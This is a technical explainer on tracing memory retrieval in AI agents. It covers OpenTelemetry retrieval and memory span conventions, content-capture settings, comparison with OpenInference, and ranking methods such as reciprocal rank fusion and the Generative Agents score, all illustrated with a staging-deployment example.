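# Logging and tracing of memory retrieval in AI agents

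## Agent memory retrieval and how software traces work

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a large language model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as running a command or editing a file. Many agents also save notes as they work, such as facts about a user, summaries of finished tasks, and accounts of what failed. Before a later step, the agent software searches these notes and adds some of them to the model's input. Logging and tracing of memory retrieval means recording that search and what the software did with the results, so that a developer can reconstruct which notes were in the model's input when it specified a given action.

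Developers need to trace memory retrieval mostly when something goes wrong. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of the field, lists four possible causes of a wrong answer. The search may have returned the wrong notes, the information may never have been stored, a summary may have dropped a detail, or the model may have reasoned badly over correct material. Developers can't tell these cases apart from the answer alone, so they have borrowed distributed tracing, which engineers already used to follow one request through the many programs behind a website.

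### Why an agent needs a memory store

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Anthropic describes its Messages API, which other programs use to call its Claude models, as stateless, so the calling program sends the whole conversation every time. OpenAI describes its text generation requests the same way, and developers must include any earlier output they want the model to use. Anthropic now offers a beta feature, message threads, that stores the conversation on its servers so that later requests carry only the new messages. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, so it does not serve as long-term memory.

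In each call, the model works from its context, which consists of the instructions, messages, tool results and inserted memories in the input. Contexts have a maximum size, but an agent's work may run for weeks. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, call this the continuity problem. Du illustrates it with a debugging assistant that has no memory, so it re-reads the same introductory file every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

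The usual remedy is a memory store, a database, index or set of files that holds memory records between steps or sessions. Each record is a fact, a note, a summary or a past episode. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 such systems and distinguishes them from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program fetches passages from a fixed collection of documents to support a single answer. RAG typically only reads, whereas an agent also adds, revises and deletes records, so a developer who repeats Monday's search on Friday may get different results from those the agent saw.

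Du writes the arrangement as two equations. At step $t$ the agent receives an input $x_t$ and produces an action $a_t$:

$$a_t = \pi(x_t,\ R(M_t, x_t),\ g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

Here $M_t$ is the content of the store, $R$ is the operation that reads from it, $U$ is the operation that writes to it and tidies it, and $\pi$ is the model together with its prompt. The agent's current goals are $g_t$, feedback from its surroundings is $o_t$, and any reward signal is $r_t$. In the first equation, the store affects the action only through $R$, so retrieval is the natural place to observe its influence. In the second equation, actions affect what the agent writes to the store, which in turn affects later actions, so a single bad write can damage many later steps.

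### One retrieval, step by step

Suppose that a user asks an agent to deploy a billing service to staging, the test environment where a team tries out a new version before customers get it. The memory store holds six records. Two concern another project. The other four are:

- **M1:** Do a dry run (a rehearsal that changes nothing) before every deployment.
- **M2:** The user likes short answers.
- **M3:** The last deployment failed because an access token had expired.
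- **M4:** The staging database has moved to a new address. A long migration notice follows.

**The agent forms a query.** Some agent software searches memory before every model call. Other systems let the model decide when to search, and its output then contains a request to run a search function. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), another survey, points out that in the second design, the failure is silent if the model does not request a search it needed. The trace will also have no record of a retrieval, because none took place.

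The user's own words often make a poor query. Du's example is "Why did that crash?", which resembles many sentences but not the crash log that would answer it. In *CreaMem* (2026), a memory design for personal assistants, a planning model chooses three to six keywords for the search. The baseline system in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) searches with the original question unchanged and adds the task instructions only when it builds the input for the answering model. In both systems, the query differs from the model's final input, so a log of one cannot replace a log of the other. In the deployment example, the query is "deploy billing service to staging".

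**The store finds candidates.** A candidate is a memory record that the search considers, whether or not it comes back. Keyword search looks for shared words. It is good at exact names and poor at paraphrase. The more common method uses embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, and training has adjusted that model so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The store computes an embedding for each record in advance and one for the query when it arrives. It then compares them, usually by cosine similarity:

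$$\text{sim}(q, m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert m \rVert}$$

The value approaches 1 as the two lists, treated as arrows in space, point the same way. The search keeps the $k$ records with the highest values. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, calls this the most widely adopted baseline. However, the search always returns $k$ records, even when none is relevant, and a record can be close in meaning without being useful. Many systems therefore run keyword and embedding searches side by side. *CreaMem* takes an equal number of candidates from each and removes the duplicates.

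In the example, a filter first excludes the two records about the other project. M1 to M4 become candidates.

**The system ranks the candidates.** The first search is fast and rough, so a slower method often re-orders its results. *Compute Allocation for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval Agents* (2026) tested a pipeline in which a language model takes between 10 and 100 candidates from a keyword search and produces a final list of ten. In *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, the re-ordering model receives the query with one passage at a time and labels the passage yes or no for whether it contains relevant information. Scoring formulas vary considerably between systems. Here the order is M3, M1, M4, M2.

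**The search returns some of them.** With a limit of three, the agent software receives M3, M1 and M4. M2 stays behind.

A search can ruin an answer by leaving out records the model needs. *MemFail* (2026), a set of stress tests for memory systems, includes a case in which a woman named Amara writes postcards to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. The memory store contained enough to recover that condition, but the search returned two vaguer records, one of which mentioned only "certain visits to places". When asked whether Amara would write from a distant coastal resort, the model answered "maybe" instead of "no". Someone reading only the answer would suspect the model's reasoning, but the list of returned records shows that the search was at fault.

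**Context assembly** selects, shortens, orders and formats material into the context. It is needed because raw search results may repeat or contradict one another, and they compete for space with the rest of the input. In the example, the migration notice makes M4 too long for the space set aside for memories, so the software leaves M4 out and inserts M3 and M1.

The model requests a check of the access token, then a dry run, then the deployment. The dry run passes because it never contacts the database. The deployment fails because the service tries the old address, even though the agent had retrieved the right fact from its store.

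Some systems use retrieved records without putting them into the prompt as text. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* cites Agent S, which uses records of past tasks to narrow the plans it considers. A developer who inspected only the prompt text could miss that use of memory.

### Traces, spans and attributes

An ordinary log is a list of separate entries, and a trace adds structure to them. OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, a guide from the open-source project that maintains the most common tracing standard, explains traces in terms of spans. A span records one timed operation, with its name, start, end and identifier. It also records the identifier of its parent span, the larger operation it belongs to. The outermost span, called the root, has no parent. All spans from one run share a trace identifier and together make up the trace.

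An attribute is a named value attached to a span, such as the query text or the number of results. The value can be a number, text, a true-or-false value or a list of these, so one attribute can hold the identifiers of three returned records. OpenTelemetry publishes standard names for common attributes. The code that emits spans as the software runs is called instrumentation, and a trace contains only what someone has instrumented.

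Here is the deployment as a trace. Indentation shows which span is the parent, and the notes on the right stand for attributes.

```
handle deployment request          root span
    search memory                  query: "deploy billing service to staging"
        compute query embedding
        find candidates            M1, M2, M3, M4
        rank candidates            M3, M1, M4, M2
        return records             M3, M1, M4 (limit: 3)
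    assemble context               inserted: M3, M1; left out: M4
    call model                     output: check token, then dry run
    check access token             valid
    run deployment tool            mode: dry run
    call model                     output: deploy
    run deployment tool            mode: real; status: error
    call model                     output: report the failure to the user
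```

Only one span carries an error, but the problem began in context assembly, which finished normally. Du warns that memory faults tend to look like this, because leaving out the wrong record produces a worse result rather than the error message a crash would produce. The trace is useful here because it lists the omitted records, which it does only because a developer chose to instrument that step and attach their names.

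The memory store is often a separate program, perhaps on another company's servers, so its spans have to be joined to the agent's trace. OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* explains how. ("Context" here means a small packet of identifiers, not the model's input.) When the agent software calls the store, it sends the trace identifier and the identifier of its current span. The store creates its own spans under the same trace identifier and records the caller's span as their parent. Tracing software can then combine the spans from both programs into one trace.

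On the web these identifiers usually travel in a header, a line of metadata attached to a request. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), from the body that sets web standards, fixes its form:

```
traceparent: 00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01
```

The header contains a version number, the trace identifier, the identifier of the calling span, and a set of flags. One flag indicates whether the caller may have recorded its side of the exchange, since many systems record only a sample of their traffic to save money. If the store ignores the header or emits no spans, the agent's trace shows a single "search memory" span with nothing beneath it. The agent software still has its request and the store's reply, but it doesn't have the candidates or their order unless the store includes them in that reply.

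Memory writes can also be difficult to trace. Some agents keep replies fast by saving new records only after responding to the user, and the save may run later under its own trace. For such cases, OpenTelemetry provides span links, which connect a span in one trace to a span in another.

### Five states of a memory record

People say loosely that an agent "used" a memory. The word can mean at least five things, and the evidence for each is different.

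| State | Condition | In the deployment example |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | The memory store holds the record | M1 to M4 and the two records about another project |
| Considered | The search treats the record as a candidate | M1, M2, M3, M4 |
| Returned | The search hands the record back to the agent software | M1, M3, M4 |
| Placed in context | Context assembly puts the record, whole or shortened, into the model's input | M1, M3 |
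| Influential | The action, or its probability, would have differed had the record been absent or different | Not known from this run |

A trace may record any of the first four. The order is typical but not strict, because some agents insert a few standing records into every context without any search, so a record can reach the model without having been a candidate. "Considered" is also the least precisely defined of the four in practice. Large stores often use approximate indexes that skip most records without scoring them, so what counts as a candidate depends on the point in the search where the developer captures the list.

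Whether a memory influenced the agent depends on a comparison with a run that did not take place, one without that memory. M1 was in the context and the agent did a dry run, but even without the reminder, the model may well have requested one before deploying, in which case M1 changed nothing. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) made this comparison by generating two answers to each question, one with the retrieved records in the prompt and one without. Its categories include "ignored", for questions where the answer stayed the same. It also separates retrieval failures from utilization failures, where at least one relevant record was retrieved but the model still answered wrongly.

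A record can also influence a reply without reaching the context. M4 took the last of the three places in the search results but never reached the context. Without M4, the search would have returned M2, which was short enough to fit, and the agent's report of the failed deployment might have been briefer. If so, M4 influenced the reply by the definition in the table.

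## The OpenTelemetry conventions for retrieval and memory operations

A semantic convention is a published set of names for spans and attributes, with a definition of each name and a rule for when to record it. Suppose three teams trace the same memory search. One stores the search text in an attribute named `query`, another in `memory.search_input`, and the third in `q`. All three traces are valid OpenTelemetry, and any compatible platform will accept them, but a chart built on `query` will show data only from the first team.

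In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a guide from the AI gateway company TrueFoundry, Wang (2026) distinguishes the problem of moving trace data from that of interpreting it. OpenTelemetry solved the transport problem some time ago with a common protocol, but work on interpreting trace data from AI agents is still in progress.

In the talk *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, Groves (2026), an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, warns that mismatched attribute names cause dashboards to show zeros without any error message. With memory, a zero is easy to misread, because a panel that counts returned records would look the same if the agent had searched and found nothing. Groves also found that Spring AI, a Java framework, used the right names but sent every value as text, so the receiving platform has to convert "42" back into a number before it can add anything up.

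Each OpenTelemetry convention specifies a span's name and attributes, along with the value type and requirement level of each attribute. Instrumentation must always record Required attributes, and must record Conditionally Required ones when a stated condition holds. It should record Recommended attributes by default if their values are easy to obtain. It records Opt-In attributes only if the user enables them. The text of a retrieval query and the list of results are both Opt-In, so traces omit them by default.

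### From model calls to memory

OpenTelemetry formed a working group for generative AI (GenAI) in April 2024, according to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026). By then, several companies had invented their own attribute names. The group started with calls to language models. The mid-2024 versions of the conventions were sparse, and Groves notes that they did not cover tools, agents or retrieval.

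Version 1.37, in mid-2025, changed how instrumentation records a conversation. Earlier versions used a separate event for each message, which made long conversations hard to query. The new version replaced those events with three attributes: `gen_ai.system_instructions`, `gen_ai.input.messages` and `gen_ai.output.messages`. Together, the first two can hold the text that the model received, including any inserted memory records. Version 1.37 also replaced `gen_ai.system`, the attribute for the model's provider, with `gen_ai.provider.name`.

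Greptime lists the retrieval span among the additions in v1.40. OpenTelemetry (2026) later created a separate repository for the GenAI conventions, on 5 May, so that they could change on their own schedule. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* now directs readers of the old page there. Wang dates the move out of the main collection to June and links it to v1.42.0 of the main conventions, so the new repository probably existed for some weeks before OpenTelemetry retired the old definitions.

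OpenTelemetry marks names like `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` as moved in its old attribute list. Wang warns that the deprecation of the old definitions doesn't mean OpenTelemetry has abandoned them.

### The retrieval span

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which predates the move, defines a retrieval span as a request that fetches relevant information from a vector database (a store that searches by embedding) or a search system. The examples are about documents, but a memory search also fits the definition.

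| Attribute | Requirement level | Value |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | Required | `retrieval` |
| `error.type` | Conditionally Required, if the operation failed | The kind of error, such as `timeout` |
| `gen_ai.data_source.id` | Conditionally Required, when applicable | The identifier of the store |
| `gen_ai.provider.name` | Conditionally Required, when applicable | The AI provider |
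| `gen_ai.request.model` | Conditionally Required, if available | The model named in the request |
| `gen_ai.request.top_k` | Recommended | A number, which OpenTelemetry describes as a sampling setting |
| `server.address` | Recommended | The address of the service |
| `server.port` | Conditionally Required, if the address is set | The port of the service |
| `gen_ai.retrieval.query.text` | Opt-In | The text of the query |
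| `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` | Opt-In | The results, each with an identifier and a score |

The data source can be a database, a collection of documents, a website or any other storage that the agent uses. OpenTelemetry recommends recording the identifier that the AI system uses for it rather than the database's own name. A team that moves its agent's notes to a new database can then keep the same identifier and use it to group traces from before and after the move. However, the identifier does not show what the store contained when a trace was recorded.

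OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* allows the same attribute on the span for a whole agent run. There it identifies a data source for the run, but doesn't show that the agent searched that source.

`gen_ai.request.top_k` is confusing because "top k" has two meanings. In search, it is the number of results to return, three in the deployment example. In text generation, it is a sampling setting that limits the model's choice of each next token (a word or piece of a word) to the $k$ most probable ones. Retrieval spans and model-call spans share this attribute and its description, "The top_k sampling setting for the GenAI request". A retrieval request has no tokens to sample, so the number presumably means the result limit, but the conventions don't specify this. A chart of this attribute will mix result limits with sampling settings unless it separates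 retrieval spans from model calls.

Each entry in `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` should have at least an identifier and a score, but need not include the document's text. The attribute is Opt-In, even though the list could in principle show which records were retrieved without revealing their contents.

The span also has no attribute for the number of results. An empty result is not an error, so with default settings, a search that returned three records and a search that returned none can produce spans that differ only in their timing. The convention does not provide a list of candidates either, so the span does not record which ones the search considered and rejected. The retrieval span also has no attributes for re-ordering the results, which is a further operation.

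### When the search is a tool call

In agents that let the model decide when to search, the search often runs as a tool. OpenTelemetry has a separate span for tool calls, `execute_tool`. Since v1.41, the span name must include the tool's name after `execute_tool`, so a memory search might appear as `execute_tool search_notes`.

OpenTelemetry recommends recording the tool's name, its type and the call identifier on this span. One of the three types is `datastore`, for tools that query outside data. The call identifier also appears in the model's request for the tool, so a developer can match the search to the model output that contains the request if the trace includes the model's messages.

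The arguments and the result are both Opt-In. In the deployment example, the query would be somewhere in the arguments, and M3, M1 and M4 somewhere in the result, in whatever format the tool uses. Neither attribute has a standard place for record identifiers or scores, so a program that reads these traces needs separate code for each memory tool.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. If the memory store sits behind an MCP server, the span for a memory search may be called `tools/call search_notes`. Greptime explains that MCP instrumentation should add its details to an existing tool span when it detects one, instead of creating a second. Duplicate spans can still occur, making one memory search look like two. Groves advises developers who see them to check whether an add-on library is recording an operation that the framework already records.

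Automatic instrumentation may also miss tools that a team wrote itself, and OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add spans for them by hand. When an agent reads its notes with an ordinary file command, the trace may contain a tool span for the command but nothing that identifies it as a memory read.

### The memory spans

The pre-move text has no memory spans. By August 2026, Wang listed memory operations among the current conventions. The most detailed description of them is Latitude's *Memory*, the documentation of a tracing platform that accepts these spans. Latitude describes them as standard OpenTelemetry. However, it marks only the operation name as required and gives no requirement levels for the other attributes, so it is better evidence for the names than for the rules.

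There are seven operations:

| Operation | What the agent software does |
|---|---|
| `create_memory` | Creates new records |
| `update_memory` | Changes existing records |
| `upsert_memory` | Creates or updates, without specifying which |
| `delete_memory` | Deletes records, or the whole store's contents if the span has no record identifier |
| `search_memory` | Queries or retrieves records |
| `create_memory_store` | Sets up a store |
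| `delete_memory_store` | Deletes a store and everything in it |

Some of these definitions can lead to mistakes. An `upsert_memory` span doesn't show whether the agent added a record or overwrote one, so a developer can't use it to tell when an old fact disappeared. If an agent deletes one outdated note but its instrumentation fails to record the identifier, Latitude would treat the `delete_memory` span as a deletion of everything in the store.

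`search_memory` covers every kind of read, whether the agent searches with a query or fetches a record by its identifier. A fetch by identifier has no query text to record, so a span without a query can mean either that the agent fetched a record this way or that content capture was off.

Five attributes describe the memory itself:

| Attribute | Value |
|---|---|
| `gen_ai.memory.store.id` | The store that the operation used |
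| `gen_ai.memory.record.id` | The record that the operation touched |
| `gen_ai.memory.record.count` | The number of records affected or returned |
| `gen_ai.memory.query.text` | The search query |
| `gen_ai.memory.records` | A list of records, each with an identifier and its content |

The count lets a developer tell an empty search from a successful one without seeing any text, which fills one gap in the retrieval span. The store identifier serves the same purpose as `gen_ai.data_source.id`. Latitude suggests one store per user, with names such as `user/usr_4f2a`, to keep each person's memories separate.

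`gen_ai.memory.record.id` holds a single identifier, so when an agent updates one note, the span can identify the note without including its text. A search usually returns several records, and their identifiers go in `gen_ai.memory.records` alongside their content. A team that leaves out this attribute to protect users' privacy also loses the identifiers. Its traces may still show which record an agent changed, but not which records it read.

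Latitude doesn't show where in the span a record's relevance score belongs. It describes each entry in `gen_ai.memory.records` as an identifier with content, but it also says that its display of search results includes each record's relevance score. A team that needs scores should check that they reach its tracing platform.

### The deployment search, with and without content

In the deployment example, the agent searched for "deploy billing service to staging" and received M3, M1 and M4. The `search_memory` span below shows that search with default settings. The example assumes the query and records are Opt-In here, as they are on the retrieval span.

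```
search_memory
    parent:                        handle deployment request
    duration:                      38 ms
    gen_ai.operation.name:         search_memory
    gen_ai.memory.store.id:        agent/deployment-assistant
    gen_ai.memory.record.count:    3
```

And here is the same search with content capture switched on:

```
search_memory
    parent:                        handle deployment request
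    duration:                      38 ms
    gen_ai.operation.name:         search_memory
    gen_ai.memory.store.id:        agent/deployment-assistant
    gen_ai.memory.record.count:    3
    gen_ai.memory.query.text:      "deploy billing service to staging"
    gen_ai.memory.records:
        [
          { "id": "M3",
            "content": "The last deployment failed because an
                        access token had expired." },
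          { "id": "M1",
            "content": "Do a dry run before every deployment." },
          { "id": "M4",
            "content": "The staging database has moved to a new
                        address. [migration notice follows]" }
        ]
```

The deployment failed because the service tried the database's old address. The default span shows a developer that the agent searched the right store and got three records back, but not whether any of them mentioned the new address. The agent might never have saved that fact, or the search might have missed it. If the span also captures content, the developer can see that the search returned M4, the record with the new address. The developer can then rule out both explanations and look at what happened after the search.

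Even the fuller span omits M2, which the search considered and ranked last, and the filter that excluded the two records about another project. It also doesn't show that the agent software later left M4 out of the model's input. OpenTelemetry's conventions for retrieval and memory cover the returned records, so a team that wants to trace a memory record's earlier or later states has to add its own attributes or use other spans.

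OpenTelemetry gives three reasons for leaving content out by default. The text can be expensive to store, the law may restrict it, and a company may want different people to have access to user data and to performance data. These reasons apply especially to memory, because a memory store may hold what a user told the agent over many months rather than only what they typed today.

OpenTelemetry describes three ways to handle a model's instructions, inputs and outputs. The default is not to record them. A team can instead record them on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers best suited to testing environments or small volumes of data. A team can also store the text elsewhere and put only a reference to it on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this for production systems with a lot of data or sensitive content, because the team can then control access to the text separately.

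Greptime notes that many instrumentations use an environment variable, `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_MESSAGE_CONTENT`, to switch capture on. Developers may need to check whether it covers retrieved documents. In OpenTelemetry's pre-move text, these arrangements are for model messages, and the upload mechanism receives instructions, inputs and outputs, with no mention of retrieved documents. A team could therefore store every prompt and still have no separate copy of what its searches returned.

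OpenTelemetry asks instrumentation to run the upload mechanism whether or not the tracing system keeps the trace, so a team that keeps only one trace in a hundred can still save the text of every model call. However, OpenTelemetry had not yet settled on a common way to record the reference that links a trace to its saved text, and it marked that part of the conventions as unfinished.

Captured text may exceed the size that a tracing platform accepts, so OpenTelemetry allows instrumentation to shorten messages. M4, with its long migration notice, might not fit. If a trace contains only half of M4, the agent may still have received the whole record, because the text may have been shortened on the way to the tracing platform.

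A reasonable middle course is to record the identifiers of returned records without their text. A developer who writes the instrumentation by hand can do this with a custom attribute, or by switching on `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` and including only identifiers and scores. When something goes wrong, the developer can look up M4 in the memory store. But if the agent has since rewritten M4, the identifier leads to the new text, and the text the agent received may be gone. Recording a version number or a fingerprint (a short code computed from the text that changes when the text does) would at least reveal the change.

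### OpenInference, OpenLLMetry and TruLens

Many existing tools use other names, partly because they are older than the OpenTelemetry conventions. OpenInference, the convention used by Arize's tracing platform Phoenix, marks a search by setting the attribute `openinference.span.kind` to `RETRIEVER`. It records the query in a general attribute for a span's input and the results in a list of documents, each of which can have an identifier, text, a score and metadata. It has a separate span for re-ordering results.

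| | OpenTelemetry retrieval span | `search_memory` span, as Latitude describes it | OpenInference retriever span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | `gen_ai.retrieval.query.text` | `gen_ai.memory.query.text` | `input.value` |
| Results | `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` | `gen_ai.memory.records` | `retrieval.documents` |
| Each result | Identifier and score | Identifier and content | Identifier, content, score and metadata |
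| Number of results | Only by counting the list | `gen_ai.memory.record.count` | Only by counting the list |

The OpenInference retriever span has the most convenient layout for debugging an agent because each record's text and score appear together. However, it was designed for document retrieval and has no counterpart to `update_memory` or `delete_memory`, so an agent's memory writes may appear only as tool calls or general-purpose spans.

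Groves puts OpenInference in the lowest group of a ranking of tracing libraries because it emits its own `llm.*` attributes for model calls, and its adapter for some newer frameworks renames `gen_ai.*` attributes to `llm.*` ones. Data in this form works properly only with platforms that support OpenInference. The criticism is fair if the goal is a single standard, but it doesn't address how much the spans record. Groves also works for a competing vendor and presents the ranking as a personal one.

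Traceloop's *GenAI Semantic Conventions* describes the company's OpenLLMetry as an extension of the OpenTelemetry conventions, with additional attributes for prompts, completions and token usage. According to Groves, OpenLLMetry switched from `llm.*` names to `gen_ai.*` names in early 2026. As of May, only the libraries for OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock and Gemini had changed. OpenLLMetry emits the old names alongside the new ones so that existing dashboards keep working.

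TruLens, a tool for evaluating AI applications, uses attributes that begin with `ai.observability`. TruLens' *Semantic Conventions* explains how to connect existing code to them. The developer specifies which argument holds the query and that the function's return value holds the results, and TruLens reads both when the function runs. This suits teams with a home-made memory search, because they don't have to rewrite it. For popular frameworks such as LangChain and LlamaIndex, TruLens supplies wrappers that produce retrieval, tool and generation spans without this setup.

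Software can translate between these conventions, but translation may lose information. An OpenTelemetry retrieval span has an obvious place for the identifier and score from OpenInference, but not for the text. If a span with only identifiers and scores is converted to OpenInference, the text that a Phoenix user expects to read will be missing. Groves's diagram shows conversions inside the application, on arrival at the platform and again before display, so information can be lost at several points.

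Groves advises checking the raw span data rather than trusting a claim of compatibility. OpenTelemetry's Weaver can automate part of this check by comparing attributes with the official list. A coding model asked to write instrumentation is likely to use names from before v1.37, because most of the published code does, unless the developer gives it the current documentation.

### Whether the standard is stable

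OpenTelemetry gives each convention a status. "Stable" means developers can rely on the names, while "Development" means the names may still change. Two accounts from summer 2026 differ on which status applies to the retrieval and memory conventions.

Shah (2026) reported in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* on 22 June that the working group had released a stable specification that month. Two months later, Wang wrote that the new repository still marked the conventions as Development and had no official release as of 21 August.

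Wang's account is much more convincing than Shah's. It is later, gives the date of the check, and agrees with the older evidence. Greptime found in May that the conventions were still in Development, with no public timetable for making them stable. OpenTelemetry's own text from before the conventions moved to a new repository has the same label, but it is too old to rule out a change in June. Shah's sample code is also supposed to follow the new standard, but it sets `gen_ai.system`, which v1.37 had replaced the year before, and records token counts under `usage.input_tokens`, without OpenTelemetry's `gen_ai.` prefix. Shah may have mistaken the move for a stable release.

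The retrieval and memory spans are therefore usable but unfinished. OpenObserve, another monitoring vendor, also advises readers to treat the agent attributes as provisional.

Because the conventions are unfinished, OpenTelemetry tells the makers of instrumentation that follows v1.36 or earlier not to change what it emits by default. To get the newer conventions in a trace, a user has to set the variable `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN` to `gen_ai_latest_experimental`. Even OpenTelemetry's own Python libraries, which Groves rates among the best, still defaulted to a format derived from v1.28 in May.

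A developer can therefore install an official library with its default settings and get traces that follow conventions from before the retrieval span existed. Turning on the newer conventions doesn't turn on content capture, which has to be enabled separately, or create a `search_memory` span if nobody has written instrumentation for the memory store. Before relying on such traces, a team should run a search whose results it already knows and check that the query and the record identifiers appear in the trace. It should also record which version of the conventions produced each set of traces, because if OpenTelemetry renames `gen_ai.memory.records`, a search for the attribute will silently miss data stored under the other name.

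## Recording how memories were ranked

When content capture is on, a `search_memory` span shows which records a search returned, but not how the search selected them. Most current memory systems select records in several stages, and any stage can drop the record the agent needs.

*Cognis* (Daftari, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes the memory system of the AI company Lyzr and sorts 50 of its wrong answers by cause. In 34% of cases, the store held the right record but the search did not return it. In 28%, an adjustment for dates ranked the wrong record too high, and in 22%, a second model that re-orders the results ranked the right record too low. In the remaining 16%, the right records were ranked well but the system reasoned incorrectly from them. The sample is small and covers only questions about time, but the date and re-ordering errors make up half of it, and a list of returned records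 would not explain them.

### From query to ranked list

One user question can produce several queries, so a single query attribute can't record them all. *MemFuse* (2026), a system that merges memories from different sources, runs an embedding search for the original question and for up to three rewritten versions. It also runs a separately worded keyword search, and a search by date if its planning step identifies the time period with high confidence.

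Filters remove records before the search scores them. *Cognis* keeps old versions of each fact but normally searches only current ones. It lifts that filter when a question contains words such as "previous" or "all my", so rewording a question may change which records it searches. An excluded record has no score, so a log of scores can't show why it is missing.

The remaining records go through embedding search, keyword search or both. Embedding search scores records by cosine similarity, which never exceeds 1. Keyword search usually uses BM25, which adds to a record's score for each query word the record contains and gives more weight to words that are rare in the store. BM25 scores have no upper limit, so *MemFit* (2026), another memory design, normalises the two scores before combining them.

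Reciprocal rank fusion (RRF) avoids this problem by ignoring the scores and using only each record's position in each list:

$$\text{RRF}(m) = \sum_i \frac{1}{c + r_i(m)}$$

Here $r_i(m)$ is the position of record $m$ in list $i$, and $c$ is a constant. A list that doesn't contain the record adds nothing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with $c = 60$, in which a text ranked third by keywords and seventh by embeddings scores 1/63 + 1/67, or about 0.031. A text ranked first in one list and missing from the other would score only 1/61, or about 0.016, so a text with a moderate rank in both lists can score higher than one ranked first in a single list.

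The value 60 is a common default. *Retrieval-Enhanced Named Entity Recognition* (2024) traces it to the original 2009 paper on RRF, where it gave the best average result, and adds that the best value depends on the application. *Cognis* uses 10. With 60, first place adds about 15% more to the score than tenth place, and with 10, it adds about 82% more.

*An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval* (2022) found that RRF beat keyword search alone and embedding search alone on most datasets, but that a weighted sum of normalised scores could always do better with a well-chosen weight. RRF also discards how well each record matched, which a developer may want to know later. When nothing in the store is relevant, a record may still come first in both lists and get the same fused score as a perfect match would.

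Many systems then pass the top candidates to a cross-encoder, a model that reads the query and one record together and outputs a relevance score. This takes longer than comparing embeddings, so *MemFit* does it only for the top 50 candidates and some related records it adds.

The last stage is the cut-off. Most systems keep the first $k$ records. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) instead sets a limit in tokens and adds records in order until the next one would exceed it. The number of results then depends on their length, and one long record can exclude several short ones ranked below it.

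Memory systems from 2025 and 2026 combine these stages in different ways. *The Token Efficient Memory Algorithm*, from Mem0, a company that sells a memory service, describes separate scores for meaning, keywords and entities (the people and things a text names).

| System | Searches | Combination | Final selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hindsight is 20/20* | Embeddings, keywords, links between records, dates | RRF with a constant of 60 | Cross-encoder, then a token limit |
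| Daftari and colleagues | Embeddings, keywords | RRF with a constant of 10, weighted 70% to 30%, then an adjustment for dates | Cross-encoder |
| *MemFit* | Embeddings, keywords | Normalised scores | Cross-encoder |
| Mem0 | Embeddings, keywords, entities | One combined score | Optional reranker, off by default |

*CreaMem* and *MemFuse* also use RRF, as does *Twists and Turns* (2026), which then adds records directly connected to the best matches.

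### The Generative Agents score

An older approach adds up several reasons for recalling a memory. It comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), which describes a simulated town whose characters keep a running list of what they observe. The score is a weighted sum:

$$s(m) = w_{\text{rel}} \cdot \text{relevance}(m) + w_{\text{rec}} \cdot \text{recency}(m) + w_{\text{imp}} \cdot \text{importance}(m)$$

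Relevance is the cosine similarity between the record and the current situation. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that a language model gives the record when the software creates it. For example, cleaning a room got 2, and asking a crush on a date got 8. Recency is multiplied by 0.995 for each hour of game time since the software last retrieved the record, so after a week it is about 43% of its starting value. The software scales all three to between 0 and 1 and gives each a weight of 1.

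Each retrieval resets a memory's recency, which makes that memory more likely to be retrieved again. A developer who repeats a search on the live store to investigate a fault can therefore change later rankings.

Many later systems keep the sum but change its weights or terms. *AURA* (2026), an agent design meant to anticipate users' needs, weights recency and relevance at 0.3 each and importance at 0.4. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026), a study of memory in coding agents, uses 0.5 for recency, 3 for relevance and 2 for importance. *GATSim* (2025), a traffic simulation, adds matching by place and time. *MEMOIR* (2026) revises a record's importance over time instead of fixing it at the start.

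### A near miss in the deployment example

Suppose the deployment agent uses the Generative Agents score and returns two records. The values below are scaled over all six records in the store, and the filter has already excluded the two about the other project.

| Record | Relevance | Recency | Importance | Score with equal weights | Score with recency doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1: do a dry run | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
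| M2: short answers | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| M3: expired token | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| M4: new database address | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

With equal weights, the search returns M3 and M1. M4's score is 0.1 too low to be included, so the agent never receives the new address and the deployment fails.

If a developer doubles the recency weight, M4 replaces M1, and the agent gets the new address but not the reminder to do a dry run. Any recency weight above 4/3 causes this switch. A library's default setting could also cause it. LangChain's *GenerativeAgentMemory* gives importance a default weight of 0.15, and with the other two weights at 1, M4 would score 1.29 and M1 would score 1.22.

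A log with only identifiers and final scores would contain this for the two searches:

```
M3 2.1    M1 1.9
M3 2.8    M4 2.3
```

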